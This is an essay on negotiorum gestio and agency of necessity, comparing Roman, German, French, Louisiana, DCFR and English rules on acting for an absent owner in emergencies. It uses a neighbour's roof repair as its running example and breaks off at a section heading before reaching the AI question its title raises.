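# Negotiorum gestio and agency of necessity: the law of acting for someone who has not asked, and what it implies for AI in emergencies

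## Where the two doctrines come from and the questions they answer

Negotiorum gestio (Latin for "management of affairs") is a doctrine of civil law, the family of legal systems descended from Roman law. It applies when one person manages another's affairs without a mandate, meaning an instruction or authorisation that the manager has accepted, and it gives both people rights and duties. The common law, which grew out of the decisions of the English courts, has no general doctrine of this kind, only narrower rules. The best known is agency of necessity, which gives a person authority to act for someone she cannot reach when action is necessary.

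Take an ordinary case. A man is abroad when a storm tears open the roof of his house. The woman next door rings him and gets no answer. She forces the side gate, climbs up with a tarpaulin she has just bought, and the next morning signs a roofer's order form in the owner's name. She is the intervener, or in civil-law language the gestor. The owner is the principal, although he never appointed her to anything. What she did raises four questions:

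1. Was the act lawful? Forcing a gate and climbing about on someone's roof is normally a trespass, so she needs a justification.
2. Does it bind the owner to outsiders? The roofer has a signed order and wants to send his bill to the man whose name is on it.
3. What does she owe if it goes badly? Suppose she ties the tarpaulin down carelessly and rain ruins the bedroom underneath.
4. Who pays? She may want reimbursement, which is the money she spent. Remuneration, a fee for her own work, is a different claim, and so is compensation if she falls off the ladder.

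A finding that she did the right thing doesn't settle all of these questions, because the law sets separate conditions for each. A shipping case shows how the second and fourth can have different answers on the same facts. In 1975 salvors took a cargo of wheat off a ship stranded in the South China Sea and stored it in Manila. That made them bailees, people who hold goods that belong to someone else, as a carrier or a warehouse does. The wheat's owner knew where it was and sent no instructions. Lord Diplock said in the House of Lords that the salvors could recover the storage charges, even though they could have contacted the owner at any time. The Court of Appeal's *Industrie Chemiche Italia Centrale v Alexandra G Tsavliris Maritime Co* (1990) quotes his speech at length. For the salvors' own expenses, the owner's failure to send instructions was enough. Their ability to reach the owner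 might have mattered if the warehouses had been suing the owner directly, on contracts made in the owner's name.

According to Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, whether the intervener was right to step in matters in most European civil law systems only when she makes a claim. The owner can demand an account from her, and damages for bad management, even if she should not have stepped in. If his claims depended on her intervention being justified, he would have less protection against a self-interested meddler than against a well-meaning friend, when he needs more.

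The roofer's bill is the hardest of the four for civil lawyers. If the owner comes home and approves the order, he ratifies it, and the law treats it as if he had authorised it from the start. If he doesn't approve, there is no settled general rule on who is party to the contract. The Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *Tripartite Relationships in the Law of Negotiorum Gestio* (2025) describes this as a classic problem that remains unresolved.

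All four questions involve a trade-off that the legal scholar Dornis finds in virtually every legal system. The more freedom the owner has from interference, the less room others have to help him. One common way to manage this trade-off is to look to the owner's presumed will, meaning what he would have wanted if the helper had been able to ask him, judged from what others can know of him.

### A remedy for absent Romans

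The Roman texts survive in the Digest, the collection of jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. Book 3, title 5 comments on an edict of the praetor, the magistrate who ran the civil courts and announced which claims he would hear. In Scott's translation, *The Digest or Pandects* (1932), the praetor promises a legal action "where anyone has transacted the business of another", or has looked after what a person left at death.

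Ulpian, a jurist of the early third century, opens the title with the reason for the edict. People who were away, with nobody to represent them, could lose possession of their property, see it sold, forfeit something they had pledged, or face an action for a penalty. The danger he describes comes from creditors and courts, not from storms. Sayın (2023), in *Negotiorum Gestio As a Source of Obligation*, likewise traces the doctrine to the courtroom, where one citizen defended another who was absent. Romans who left the city on public or military service, and later merchants who left Italy, could appoint a manager for their property before they went, but the edict also covered a friend whom nobody had appointed.

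Gaius, writing in the second century, explains that the remedy applied even if the absent man did not know anyone was acting for him, and that it gave each side an action against the other. The principal could make the intervener account for what he had done, hand over anything he had kept, and pay if he had managed the business badly. The intervener could recover his expenses and the debts he had taken on, provided he had managed the business properly. Jansen thinks the principal's claim developed before the intervener's, which fits a remedy designed to protect people who were away.

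Under the Digest, a man who repaired another's building or treated another's sick slave could claim his costs even if the building later burned down or the slave died. The work had to be worth starting, and the jurists already disagreed about what that meant.

They also extended the action well beyond cases of absence and danger. In one passage, the Lusitanians capture three men and release one to fetch the ransom for all three. He never returns, the other two have to pay his ransom as well as their own, and the jurist Servius thinks it just to give them an action against him. Other texts concern collecting a debt or buying a farm for someone else, and Sayın remarks that any urgency in these cases is weak at best.

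Rome needed a separate doctrine of negotiorum gestio partly for social reasons. Jansen traces it to the duties that close associates, and patrons and their dependants, owed one another. No court would force a man to help his friend, but once he had helped, the courts would deal with the expenses and the damage.

The rest of the answer lies in gaps in Roman law. Contract law was narrow, and none of its categories covered a favour done for someone who didn't know about it. There was also no general claim for unjust enrichment, under which a person must give back a benefit that the law does not let him keep for nothing. Sayın stresses that Rome had no direct agency either, so one person could not simply make a contract that took effect between two others. A friend who borrowed money to save an absent man's land therefore owed that money himself, and the edict gave him a way to pass the debt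 on.

### How its purpose changed

The Digest contains a passage on the man who meddles in another's affairs purely for his own profit. He is liable to the owner, and he can recover from the owner only the amount by which the owner is better off. This is a rule about restitution, or giving back what one should not keep, and has little to do with friendship. Sayın considers it likely that later editors added the passage because classical law had no general enrichment claim to cover such cases.

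Medieval lawyers extended negotiorum gestio far beyond the case of the helpful friend. From the twelfth century, church lawyers taught that a sinner had to restore what was not his before he could be forgiven, and the doctrine was a flexible tool for making people restore things. Martinus, an early commentator on the Roman texts, used it to give a claim to a man who had built on someone else's land, whether or not he had acted in good faith. Jansen reports an influential opinion that allowed a claim even where the owner had protested against the intervention.

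Eighteenth-century natural lawyers, who wanted to derive law from reason, had trouble with an obligation that nobody had agreed to. Grotius had already written that the action for negotiorum gestio came from the civil law alone and had none of the natural foundations of an obligation. The natural lawyers responded by imagining a contract, combining the intervener's intention to act for the owner with the owner's presumed consent. Modern economic analysis gives nearly the same explanation, that the law supplies the bargain the parties would have struck if they could have reached each other more easily.

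The fiction of presumed consent is historically wrong. Sayın points out that the Roman jurists distinguished negotiorum gestio from a contract precisely by the lack of any agreement. But the fiction narrowed the doctrine in practice. We can easily presume that a man abroad wants a hole in his roof covered, but it is much harder to presume that he wants his kitchen repainted, however badly it needs it. Jansen makes the general point that nobody has to put up with merely useful interference, so a doctrine based on presumed consent ends up confined to preventing harm. By the nineteenth century, legal writers treated selfless help in an emergency as the standard case and had begun to argue about whether the helper should also receive a fee.

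From the end of the nineteenth century, some legal systems began to use the doctrine as a basis for rescuers' injury claims. In German law today, a rescuer who gets hurt can use it to claim damages from the person in danger. Lawyers discuss the driver who tries to avoid hitting a cyclist as one such case. This puts the risks of a rescue on the person who needed it, a principle that Jansen insists nobody had connected with negotiorum gestio before the twentieth century.

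Most real cases, Jansen says, are about recourse, meaning who finally bears a cost that somebody else has already paid. For example, a public authority puts out a fire, which was its job anyway, and then sends a bill, or someone performs services under a contract that turns out to be void. The textbook picture of the brave neighbour is therefore a poor guide to what courts spend their time on.

### Who has the doctrine, and who is wary of it

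Nearly every civil-law country has some form of negotiorum gestio. Sayın treats the French, Austrian, German and Swiss codes as the models for the others, and the doctrine also appears in the codes of the Netherlands, Portugal, Greece, Turkey and Louisiana. Scotland has the doctrine without a code, and Jansen describes the Scottish rules as basically those of classical Rome. The European Union's Rome II Regulation, which determines which country's law governs non-contractual obligations, also covers it. The United Kingdom kept that regulation after leaving the Union, so an English judge may have to decide which country's negotiorum gestio applies to a dispute, even though English law has no doctrine of that name.

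Legal systems that recognise negotiorum gestio differ considerably. German law can give the intervener damages for personal injury and sometimes a fee, while French and Scots law recognise no claim to a fee. Austria is the most reluctant of the codified systems. Its civil code starts from the principle that intervening in another person's affairs is normally contrary to law, and Austrian writers accept the doctrine but agree that it should be kept narrow. Sayın links this caution to the same natural-law thinking that produced the emergency model. The connection makes sense, because if only presumed consent can excuse interference, then interference without it is a wrong.

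Classical Islamic law was even more restrictive. It used the term *fuzuli* for someone who dealt with another person's property without legal permission, but on Sayın's account it did not treat his intervention as a source of obligation, whether he meant to benefit the owner or himself. There were exceptions: someone who found an abandoned child, lost property or a runaway slave might recover the cost of upkeep, and some rescues at sea earned a customary payment. But a rescuer had no claim if he had acted for the love of God rather than to be repaid.

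### The common law's refusal

English law starts from the opposite position to the Roman edict. The standard authority is the Court of Appeal's 1886 decision in *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance Co*. The owner of a life insurance policy had mortgaged it to secure a loan and later paid two annual premiums. After the policy was sold, the court held that he could not recover those premiums from the proceeds before the lender took its share. Bowen LJ said, in words English lawyers still quote, that money or labour one person spends to preserve another's property creates no obligation to repay, because "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs".

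On that principle, the woman next door gets nothing for her tarpaulin. But the facts of the case were very different from hers. The man who paid the premiums had his own stake in the policy, his opponent was a secured lender, nobody was absent, and there was no emergency. Bowen LJ stated the principle much more broadly than the dispute required, which may be one reason later courts have found so many ways to avoid applying it.

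Lawyers usually call help that falls under Bowen LJ's rule "officious", meaning that it was given without a reason the law accepts, so the helper gets neither protection nor repayment. In the UK Supreme Court's *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012), Lord Sumption repeated the rule and contrasted it with the civil law, but conceded that the exceptions "have over the years become more important than the rule".

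Those exceptions began at sea. A ship's master in a foreign port, with a damaged hull and a perishable cargo, might have to wait months for a reply from the cargo owners. He worked for the shipowner, and the cargo owners had not appointed him. The judges nevertheless allowed him to act for the cargo owners, within limits they worked out over the nineteenth century. One judge called him their "involuntary agent". Another, in an 1863 decision that the Court of Appeal also quotes, explained that the law presumed his authority because the owners had "no means of expressing their wishes". Ulpian had given much the same reason for the edict.

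The resemblance may come from Roman law. Aitken's 1988 article *Negotiorum Gestio and the Common Law* looks at four people whom English law does repay for unrequested help: the ship's master, the salvor, the person who honours someone else's bill of exchange (a written order to pay, which merchants used to settle debts abroad), and the stranger who pays for a burial. He argues that they are linked by the courts that first heard their claims. The Court of Admiralty heard the first three and the church courts heard the fourth, and the judges in both had trained in Roman law.

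The theory is attractive, but the evidence for it is uneven. The Roman training is well documented, but for burials Aitken has to infer from the absence of lawsuits that estates were repaying strangers without dispute. He also admits that two legal systems can reach similar answers without either borrowing from the other. Even so, he draws the strong conclusion that the exceptions are historical relics and the list is permanently closed. Sheehan's *Negotiorum Gestio* (2008) argues nearly the opposite, that English law already recognises a form of the doctrine, one quite unlike the German version but close to some other civil-law ones. Lord Sumption's remark about the exceptions fits Sheehan's view better than it fits a closed list. But he was dealing with a shipowner left holding a customer's cargo after their contract had ended, and he specified that such a person is not an officious volunteer.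 His remark therefore leaves the woman on the ladder in roughly the same legal position as Bowen LJ did.

### One institution, several jobs

Jansen thinks the civil law uses negotiorum gestio for too many purposes. He calls it a legal chameleon because its wording is loose enough for lawyers to use it whenever they see a gap in contract, tort or unjust enrichment. In its widest modern forms, a single finding that the intervention was justified can support claims for reimbursement, a fee and damages for injury. In some systems of the French tradition, it can also give the intervener power to bind the owner. Jansen sees little reason why claims with such different purposes should all depend on the same test, and in 2012 he found it remarkable that nobody had openly discussed this. He would first assign each claim to the branch of law it belongs to, then ask whether negotiorum gestio still has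 a place.

The criticism is weaker for the owner's claims, because most systems already let him sue whether or not the intervention was justified. It is difficult to answer for the intervener's claims. When the owner repays the price of the tarpaulin, he pays for something that kept his house dry. If the woman next door broke her leg on the way down, he gained nothing from the injury and did not cause the storm, so making him pay for it needs a different justification.

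## When civil law permits managing another's affairs

The woman next door can make the owner pay for her tarpaulin only if she was legally justified in stepping in. Civil codes word the test differently, but the requirements are much the same. The affair must be someone else's, and she must intend to act for that person. She must not already have a mandate or duty to do what she does. Her act must be useful and fit the owner's actual will, or his presumed will if his actual will isn't known.

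In the twentieth century, some German and French writers wanted this test to settle nearly every legal question between the intervener and the owner. Passing it would give the intervener a defence to the trespass as well as a claim for her costs, and the owner's claims for bad management would also depend on it. Jansen reports that no legal system adopted the theory, so the conditions still matter mostly for what the intervener can claim from the owner.

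### Whose affair it is

Sometimes it is obvious whose affair is being managed. Anyone who sees a stranger patching a roof can tell that she is doing the homeowner's work. But when someone buys a postage stamp for a collector without a mandate, which Jansen mentions among the cases civil lawyers argue over, nothing about the purchase reveals whom the buyer had in mind.

A German case about forest fires turned this difference into a rule of proof. In 1959 sparks from locomotives started several fires. A local commune sent its volunteer fire service and asked the Federal Railways to cover the cost. The appeal court refused to apply negotiorum gestio because the fire service had been doing its own public duty, and the judges found it unthinkable that it had also meant to do a favour for whoever started the fires.

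Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, disagreed in its *Funkenflug-decision* (1963), whose name means "flying sparks". If an affair by its nature belongs to somebody else, even in part, a court presumes that the intervener meant to act for that person unless whoever denies it proves otherwise. The fires were partly the railway's affair because it had to compensate the forest owners even if it was not at fault. If the act is outwardly neutral, like buying the stamp, the person who relies on the intention has to prove it.

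It is hard to see how the railway could have rebutted the presumption, as the judges admitted. In cases like this one, courts infer the intention to act for another from whose interests were at stake. Jansen says many European courts treat negotiorum gestio mainly as a way to share burdens fairly, and on that approach the intervener's state of mind is irrelevant.

Mixed motives are rarely a problem in Germany for the same reason. The Bundesgerichtshof accepted that someone can manage another person's affair even when she acts mainly to protect her own interests and only incidentally for that person. The Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR), a model code by European academics that has no official force, is stricter. It requires a "predominant intention of benefiting another" (von Bar, Clive and colleagues, 2009, *Principles, Definitions and Model Rules of European Private Law*). If the woman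 next door ties down the loose tiles chiefly because they keep landing on her greenhouse, she qualifies in Germany but probably not under the DCFR.

An intervener can also be wrong about whose affair it is. In one Digest passage, someone pays to stop the killing of a slave he thinks belongs to Titius. The slave actually belongs to Sempronius, who has to repay the intervener. Under the same rule in section 686 of the German Civil Code (BGB), the real principal takes on the rights and duties, whoever the intervener had in mind.

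Confusing another person's affair with one's own is more serious. If a man repairs your wall believing it is his, section 687 excludes the rules of negotiorum gestio entirely, because he never meant to act for anyone else. If he makes the opposite mistake and manages his own affairs believing they are yours, the Digest gives neither of you a claim. If a man knows the affair is yours but treats it as his own, section 687 lets you hold him to an intervener's duties, but if you do, you must give him whatever you have gained from his work.

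The Roman jurists even let a principal make something his affair by approving it afterwards. Suppose I demand money from Titius because I think he owes it to you, and he pays, although he owes you nothing. Pedius thought that if you then ratified what I had done, the affair became yours, and Titius could reclaim his money from you. But approval could not transfer a benefit from one person to another, so if I repaired a house believing you had inherited it, and someone else was the heir, your approval gave me no claim against you.

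### No mandate, and no duty

The doctrine covers people who act without a mandate, including a neighbor who wrongly believes that the owner asked her to look after his house. Ulpian gives this case and says that the action on mandate fails but the action for managing another's affairs succeeds.

Cases are harder when the intervener's duty or power comes from another source. Ulpian describes a man who was already planning to look after Titius's affairs when a third person told him to do it. Following the jurist Marcellus, he allows the man to claim against both Titius and the third person. He also counts someone who acts under pressing necessity, or merely thinks he does, as managing another's affairs, so Roman law did not require interveners to be free of all pressure. The German fire service case fits this broad approach, because the service's public duty to fight fires did not stop it from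 also managing the railway's affair.

Louisiana's highest court has taken the opposite view. The Louisiana Civil Code's *Art. 2292. Management of affairs; definition* (2025) applies to a manager who acts "without authority" to protect an owner's interests. In a 2024 dispute over gas, the court had to decide what "without authority" means.

Louisiana can pool neighbouring tracts of land into one drilling unit, so that the owners don't all sink wells to drain the same reserve. Some owners in a unit have not leased their minerals. If they make no arrangement to sell their share of what the well produces, a statute lets the unit's operator sell it and requires the operator to pay them their part of the proceeds within 180 days. An operator, BPX, deducted the cost of transporting, treating and marketing the gas from these payments, and James and Wilma Self sued on behalf of such owners. A federal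 judge held that BPX could recover these costs as a manager of the owners' affairs, and the federal appeals court asked the Louisiana Supreme Court whether that was right.

Griffin (2024), in *James Self Wilma Self v. Bpx Operating Company*, held for the majority that BPX was not a negotiorum gestor, because the statute gave it authority to sell. The majority also thought that the 1995 revision of the code, which removed the words "of his own accord", must have been meant to change something. Chief Justice Weimer dissented, arguing that the statute allows an operator to sell but does not require it to, so an operator that sells still acts voluntarily. According to the official notes to the revision, the drafters dropped the old words because the new phrase already implied them.

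When the court refused to rehear the case, Weimer added a sharper argument, which FindLaw's *James Self; Wilma Self v. BPX Operating Company* reproduces. The doctrine requires a manager to act lawfully but without authority, so if legal permission counts as authority, no act can qualify, because every lawful act is authorised. Nored, in *The Good Samaritans of Oil and Gas*, also fears that the doctrine will become nearly obsolete. She begins with the example of Fred, who puts sandbags round his neighbour Ted's house before a hurricane.

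Weimer is persuasive about the drafting history, but the dilemma seems overstated. Fred is free to stack sandbags around Ted's house without a statute empowering him, and the majority said nothing to suggest that this ordinary freedom is "authority". The majority's reading excludes people to whom a law gives a specific power over someone else's property. The DCFR also excludes them, along with anyone who owes a third party a duty to act. The German fire service's claim would probably fail under those rules, and the man in Ulpian's example would lose his claim against Titius if he had bound himself to the person who told him to act. Such people may still recover on other grounds. BPX had other arguments, including unjust enrichment, and the court left them undecided.

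### Useful at the start

Ulpian judges usefulness at the moment the intervener begins, so the man who repaired a building that later burned and the man who treated a slave who later died both keep their claims. The text is fragment 10 in Scott and fragment 9 in standard editions. Deli uses the standard number in *Egy kis kozmológia*, a study of the text's word *utiliter* ("usefully").

The rule is sensible because an intervener can decide whether a repair is worth starting but can't control whether the house later catches fire. An owner who had stayed home and hired a builder would still have to pay for the work after a fire, and it would be odd if being away made him better off.

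The difficult question is what counts as a useful start. Labeo, a jurist of the age of Augustus, accepted the claim for the burned building. Proculus, a later jurist, objected in a note on this passage that the claim should not always succeed. The owner might have abandoned the house because it wasn't worth repairing, or because he didn't think he needed it. A Roman whose crumbling building threatened his neighbours could escape their claims by giving it up, so anyone who repaired it for him would impose a burden that the law allowed him to avoid.

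Celsus, writing later still, ridiculed the argument, saying that a person who takes on something unnecessary, or something that will burden the owner, has not acted usefully to begin with. Scott's translation leaves some doubt about whether Celsus is mocking Labeo's rule or the objection to it, but the repairer of the abandoned house gets nothing either way. The three jurists disagree about how to account for the owner's plans. Labeo's rule, taken literally, leaves them out, Proculus adds them as an exception, and Celsus treats them as part of what "useful" means.

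This makes usefulness depend on the particular owner. Repairs might well have raised the price of the abandoned house, but an owner who has decided to be rid of it gains nothing he wants from them, whether he decided for financial reasons or because he had no use for the place. The jurist Scaevola also connected usefulness with the owner's approval, remarking that a court must treat anything properly done as if the owner had ratified it. On that view, calling the work useful implies that the owner ought not to object to it.

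### What the owner would have wanted

Modern codes refer explicitly to the owner's will. Section 683 of the BGB entitles the intervener to her expenses if taking on the affair was in the owner's interest and matched his will. The Federal Ministry of Justice's *German Civil Code* (2002), a current English translation, uses the phrase "real or putative intent". An older version, the German Civil Code's *Agency without specific authorisation*, has "real or presumed will". As in Ulpian, section 683 concerns the decision to take on the affair, while section 677 covers how the intervener carries it out.

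Jansen quotes the French code's earlier description of someone who willingly manages another's affair, whether or not the owner knows of it. A 2016 reform replaced this with article 1301, which also requires the person to act usefully and without the owner's opposition.

| | German BGB, sections 677–687 | French Civil Code, article 1301 | Louisiana Civil Code, article 2292 | DCFR, V.–1:101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
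| State of mind | Must not believe the affair is her own | Acts knowingly | Acts to protect the owner's interests | Mainly intends to benefit the owner |
| Mandate or duty | Has no instruction from the owner and no other right against him to act | Is under no duty to act | Acts "without authority" | A separate article excludes those with other authority or duties |
| Usefulness | Taking on the affair is in the owner's interest | Manages the affair usefully | Not part of the definition | Has a "reasonable ground for acting" |
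| Owner's will | Taking on the affair fits his real or presumed will | He doesn't know, or doesn't oppose it | Reasonably believes he would approve if he knew the circumstances | Has no reasonable ground if she should know he objects, or could have found out his wishes and didn't |

The DCFR's last condition, the most demanding in the table, requires an intervener to take any reasonable opportunity to discover the owner's wishes. The woman next door rang the owner and got no answer, so she has done what she could, unless perhaps his sister lives down the road and looks after his post. If she had never rung, she would have no reasonable ground for acting, even if he would have wanted her to go up the ladder. She could then claim only if he promptly approved afterwards. In Germany, on the wording of section 683, she would still recover because what she did matched his presumed will. The German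 code requires interveners to notify the owner and wait for his decision when waiting is safe, but this is a duty during the work and not part of the test for expenses.

Jansen thinks the European rules follow the theory of justified intervention, which no legal system had adopted, take rescue as their model, and give an unfair picture of existing European law. Sprau (2006), in *Benevolent intervention in another's affairs*, called an earlier draft balanced but thought its scope needed more discussion. The duty to ask is easier to defend than the rest of the rules, because there is no reason to let someone rely on another person's presumed will when they could have phoned and asked.

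There is a case for disregarding the owner's will if he is better off. A test of benefit alone would be simpler, because a surveyor can say what a repair adds to the value of a house, and no court would have to guess what an absent owner wanted. It would also stop owners from enjoying improvements at other people's expense.

A pure benefit test would let anyone choose how somebody else spends his money. An improvement may add more to the value of a house than it costs, but the owner may prefer to keep his savings or spend them on his daughter's wedding. A window cleaner who works through a whole street unasked and then bills every household has benefited them all, and under this test they would lose the ordinary power to refuse. The idea of a hypothetical contract also counts against a pure benefit test. If the law is supplying a bargain that the two sides couldn't reach in time, the terms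 have to be ones this owner would have accepted, and there is no reason to supply it when asking him was easy.

Under section 683 of the German rules, the owner's will determines whether he must cover the intervener's spending. If she fails that test, section 684 requires him to give up only what he has actually gained, under the law of unjust enrichment.

The tests of presumed will and benefit can give different answers when there is evidence of what the particular owner wanted. A letter to his builder or a remark to a friend can show that he had other plans, and a test of presumed will has to take those plans seriously even if they were foolish. Without such evidence, a court presumes that an absent owner wants what a sensible person would want. It is fair to object that presumed will then looks the same as benefit, and in a plain case, such as a hole in a roof, the two tests do give the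 same answer.

### Honest mistakes

Evidence of that kind may turn up too late. Suppose the owner had already agreed to have the house demolished the following week. The woman next door made a reasonable but mistaken judgement, because he had told nobody in the street and she could not have found out.

At the end of his fragment, Ulpian considers an intervener who thought he was acting usefully but did not benefit the head of the household. He answers that the intervener has no claim. Jansen says that civil lawyers have traditionally applied this objective test, whatever they called it. Supporters of the justified-intervention theory have often preferred a subjective test, which would reimburse an intervener who misread the owner's situation without being careless. Jansen finds that test plausible for the law of wrongs, which is concerned with fault, but says it has never been accepted for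 negotiorum gestio and leads to highly implausible results there.

The German code makes the same distinction. Section 678, on liability for intervening against the owner's will, applies only if the intervener ought to have realised that he would object. Section 683, on the intervener's expenses, has no such condition. So the woman with the tarpaulin doesn't have to compensate the owner for her innocent mistake, but she can't recover her expenses from him under section 683.

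Under the Louisiana article, by contrast, she would count as a manager, because a belief in the owner's approval can be reasonable even if it is false. But another article of the same code reimburses only "necessary and useful" expenses, and a new cover for a condemned roof may well be neither. She does better under the DCFR, because she had a reasonable ground for acting and no way to discover the plan. The DCFR reimburses expenses that were reasonably incurred, so the owner would probably have to pay for the tarpaulin even though it was of no use to him.

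Someone innocent loses money whichever rule a country picks. Ulpian's answer protects the owner, who has done nothing, while the neighbour chose to intervene. But she can act only on what she is able to find out, and if neighbours have to pay because of facts they could not discover, they may decide not to repair other people's roofs. The objective rule seems the better default for large bills, which can hurt an owner badly. The DCFR's answer is less alarming than Jansen suggests, though, because it comes with a duty to ask and excuses the neighbour only for what she could not reasonably have learned.

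### When the owner says no

The case is easier if the owner answers the phone and tells her to leave the roof alone, because nobody has to presume his will. Her claim under section 683 fails because she acted against his actual will, and Article 1301 doesn't cover her because it requires that the owner not object. She can't reasonably believe that he would approve, as Louisiana requires, and under the DCFR she has no reasonable ground for acting. His refusal counts even if most people would find it silly. In Germany, she might also have to pay for any resulting damage, even if she did the work carefully.

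Two owners may disagree about whether an outsider should act for them. In the Digest (fragment 8 in Scott's numbering), Ulpian reports a case from Julian in which an outsider manages the business of a partnership although one of the two partners has forbidden him to. If he can sue the partner who did not forbid it, the one who did may bear some of the cost, because partners share their losses. But if he can't sue anyone, the silent partner escapes liability because of his partner's objection. Julian allows the claim against the partner who did not forbid it, provided that the other loses nothing, either to the intervener or through his own partner. Ulpian compares this to lending money to one partner over the other's protest, where the lender can still recover the money from the borrower.

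Julian's solution treats a prohibition as personal, protecting only the man who made it. This is a little artificial, since a repair to a shared warehouse benefits both partners whatever one of them said. The partner who stayed silent pays for the whole repair, while the one who objected shares the benefit without paying. Julian evidently preferred that to making a man pay for something he had expressly refused.

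Under section 679 of the BGB, the owner's opposition doesn't count if, without the intervention, he would have failed to meet on time a duty whose performance is in the public interest or a statutory duty to maintain someone, such as a child. The intervener can then claim her expenses as if he had agreed.

Suppose the storm has also cracked the owner's chimney, which now leans over a busy pavement. He has a legal duty to keep it from falling on people, but when his neighbour phones, he tells her not to touch it. If he won't act in time, she can have it secured despite his objection and send him the bill. The same would apply to someone who feeds a child whose father is legally required to support it but refuses.

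The section covers only a duty the owner already has, so the intervener cannot invent one for him. The duty must also be unlikely to be met in time, so she cannot step in if the owner has a builder coming that afternoon. And the public must have an interest in its performance. An ordinary private debt presumably doesn't qualify, or a stranger could pay off a man's creditors against his wishes and then pursue him for the money.

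The DCFR has a similar rule with a higher threshold. The duty must be due and "urgently required as a matter of overriding public interest", and there is no separate category for family maintenance. The DCFR also describes the intervener's motive more accurately. Someone who secures a chimney over a pavement is mainly trying to help the people below, and the DCFR allows her to have that intention while still treating the reluctant owner as her principal. Neither article 1301 nor article 2292 contains such an exception, although other French or Louisiana rules may lead to the same result.

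These overrides fit the reason for respecting the owner's will. He may decide what happens to his own house and money, but the people on the pavement have not agreed to his risks. Section 679 doesn't mention dangers that threaten only the person who refuses help. So the woman next door can have the chimney secured against the owner's orders and charge him the full cost, but if she also has the hole above his bedroom covered, he owes her at most what he gained from that repair.

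## When an agent may bind a principal who cannot be reached

The neighbour also placed an order with the roofer in the owner's name. Even if she was right to climb the ladder and the owner has to pay for her tarpaulin, he is not the roofer's customer unless she had the power to make a contract on his behalf. English law gives a few people this power in an emergency and calls them agents of necessity.

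If an agent of necessity signs a contract in the principal's name, the contract is between the principal and the outsider, and each can sue the other on it. If she sells the principal's goods, the buyer becomes their owner. Someone whom the law merely permits to interfere, for example by moving a stranger's crate of fish into a cold store, has neither power. If she sells the fish, the owner can claim its value from her or from the buyer, even if both acted honestly.

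Ships' masters gained the power to borrow against an owner's property before they gained the power to sell it. Aitken connects their power to the medieval sea laws of Oleron, which let a master who needed money pledge some of the ship's gear after consulting his crew. English judges let him pledge the ship itself for repairs during a voyage. But in 1669 Chief Baron Hale thought a master could not sell the ship without the owners' consent, even in unavoidable danger. By 1809 Lord Stowell, an Admiralty judge, had accepted that a master could sell a ship abroad if the owners had no correspondent there and nobody would lend money on her security. It makes sense that the power to sell came later, because an owner can recover a pledged ship by paying the debt but can't make a buyer give her back.

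### The four conditions

The modern conditions for agency of necessity come mainly from *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock Ltd*, a 1924 judgment about furs. There must be a real commercial need to act, and the agent must have no practicable way to get instructions. She must also act in good faith in the principal's interest and do what a prudent person would do.

The usual definition of necessity comes from *Australasian Steam Navigation Co v Morse* (1872), where Sir Montague Smith spoke for the Privy Council, which heard appeals from the colonies. He said that when someone has a duty to act for another in an emergency, a course is "in a mercantile sense, necessary" if it appears best for the other in the judgement of "a wise and prudent man". Necessity in this sense overlaps a good deal with prudence. A court applying the definition also judges the agent on what she could see at the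 time. If she sells a cargo of fruit because the harbour has closed, the sale stands even if the harbour unexpectedly reopens the next day.

Lawyers word the condition about instructions differently, and the wording could decide a case. Hunter's *Necessitous Intervention with Special Reference to Preservation of Property* requires that the agent could not obtain the principal's instructions. In 2012, the UK Supreme Court described the condition as the impossibility of communicating with the owner. An Australian textbook from Thomson Reuters also accepts extraordinary difficulty. Suppose the owner reads the agent's message and never replies. The agent has communicated with the owner but has no instructions, so she might meet Hunter's condition but not the court's.

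Courts and commentators also differ on whose interest the agent must serve. The Supreme Court's summary requires her to act for the "sole benefit of the cargo", while Hunter speaks of the best interests of the parties concerned. A master who hires a tug to pull his ship off a reef saves both ship and cargo, so he could hardly meet the Supreme Court's requirement if a court took it literally.

Third parties who deal with the agent also face a problem, which Vollans, in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*, considers a paradox. A buyer of the fruit gets good title only if all the conditions hold, but he can't check them. He doesn't know whom the seller has tried to telephone, and English law doesn't let him rely on an agent's own word that she has authority. The doctrine is supposed to let people deal safely with an agent who must act quickly, but they may not learn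 whether the deal was safe until a court has examined what she did.

### Butter, tomatoes, furs and furniture

In *Sims v Midland Railway* (1913), a strike held up a consignment of butter, which began to spoil, and the railway company sold it without instructions from the owner. The court upheld the sale because the company needed to sell quickly and could not practicably have consulted the owner in time.

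In *B. Springer v. Great Western Railway Company* (1920), another railway company had agreed to carry tomatoes from Jersey to Covent Garden market in London. Bad weather delayed the ship, and a strike at Weymouth then delayed the unloading. By then some of the tomatoes had gone bad, so the company sold the consignment locally. The need to sell was at least arguable, since tomatoes, like butter, spoil quickly. But the Court of Appeal held the company liable to the owner because it could have asked him what to do when the ship arrived and didn't.

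The claimant in *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock Ltd* was a Bucharest merchant who had bought and paid for furs through London dealers during the First World War. German forces then occupied Romania, so the dealers could not deliver the furs or contact him. They sold the furs in 1917 and 1918, after prices had risen, and he claimed them when the war ended. The judge, McCardie J, was keen to extend agency of necessity and wrote that "An expanding society demands an expanding common law", but he still decided against the dealers. They had no commercial need to sell, because furs in proper storage can last for years, and he found that they had not acted in good faith.

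The Court of Appeal was harder on the seller in *Sachs v Miklos* (1948). A woman had let an acquaintance store his furniture in her house for free. Some years later she needed the room, wrote to him and tried to telephone him, and got no answer. She had the furniture auctioned, and he reappeared when the furniture was worth several times what it had fetched. The court held that she was not an agent of necessity, because there was no emergency. The furniture was in no danger, and her need for the room didn't count as a need to protect his property.

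*Munro v Willmott* (1949), a similar dispute over a car, ended in much the same way. The man holding the car repaired and sold it without the owner's knowledge, and Lynskey J rejected his defence of agency of necessity. According to *The Place of Negotiorum Gestio in English Law* (Marasinghe, 1976), the judge nevertheless deducted the £85 the man had spent on the car from the £120 it sold for, leaving him to pay the owner £35. The deduction was part of calculating her loss and didn't make the sale rightful.

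Parliament later helped people in the position of the woman with the furniture. Under the Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977, a bailee can sell goods that the owner hasn't collected if she gives him proper notice, or if she takes reasonable steps to find him and fails. She must account to him for the proceeds, but the buyer gets good title against him. The Act requires no emergency, so a bailee who has plenty of time can follow this procedure instead of having to prove necessity.

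### Why strangers are shut out

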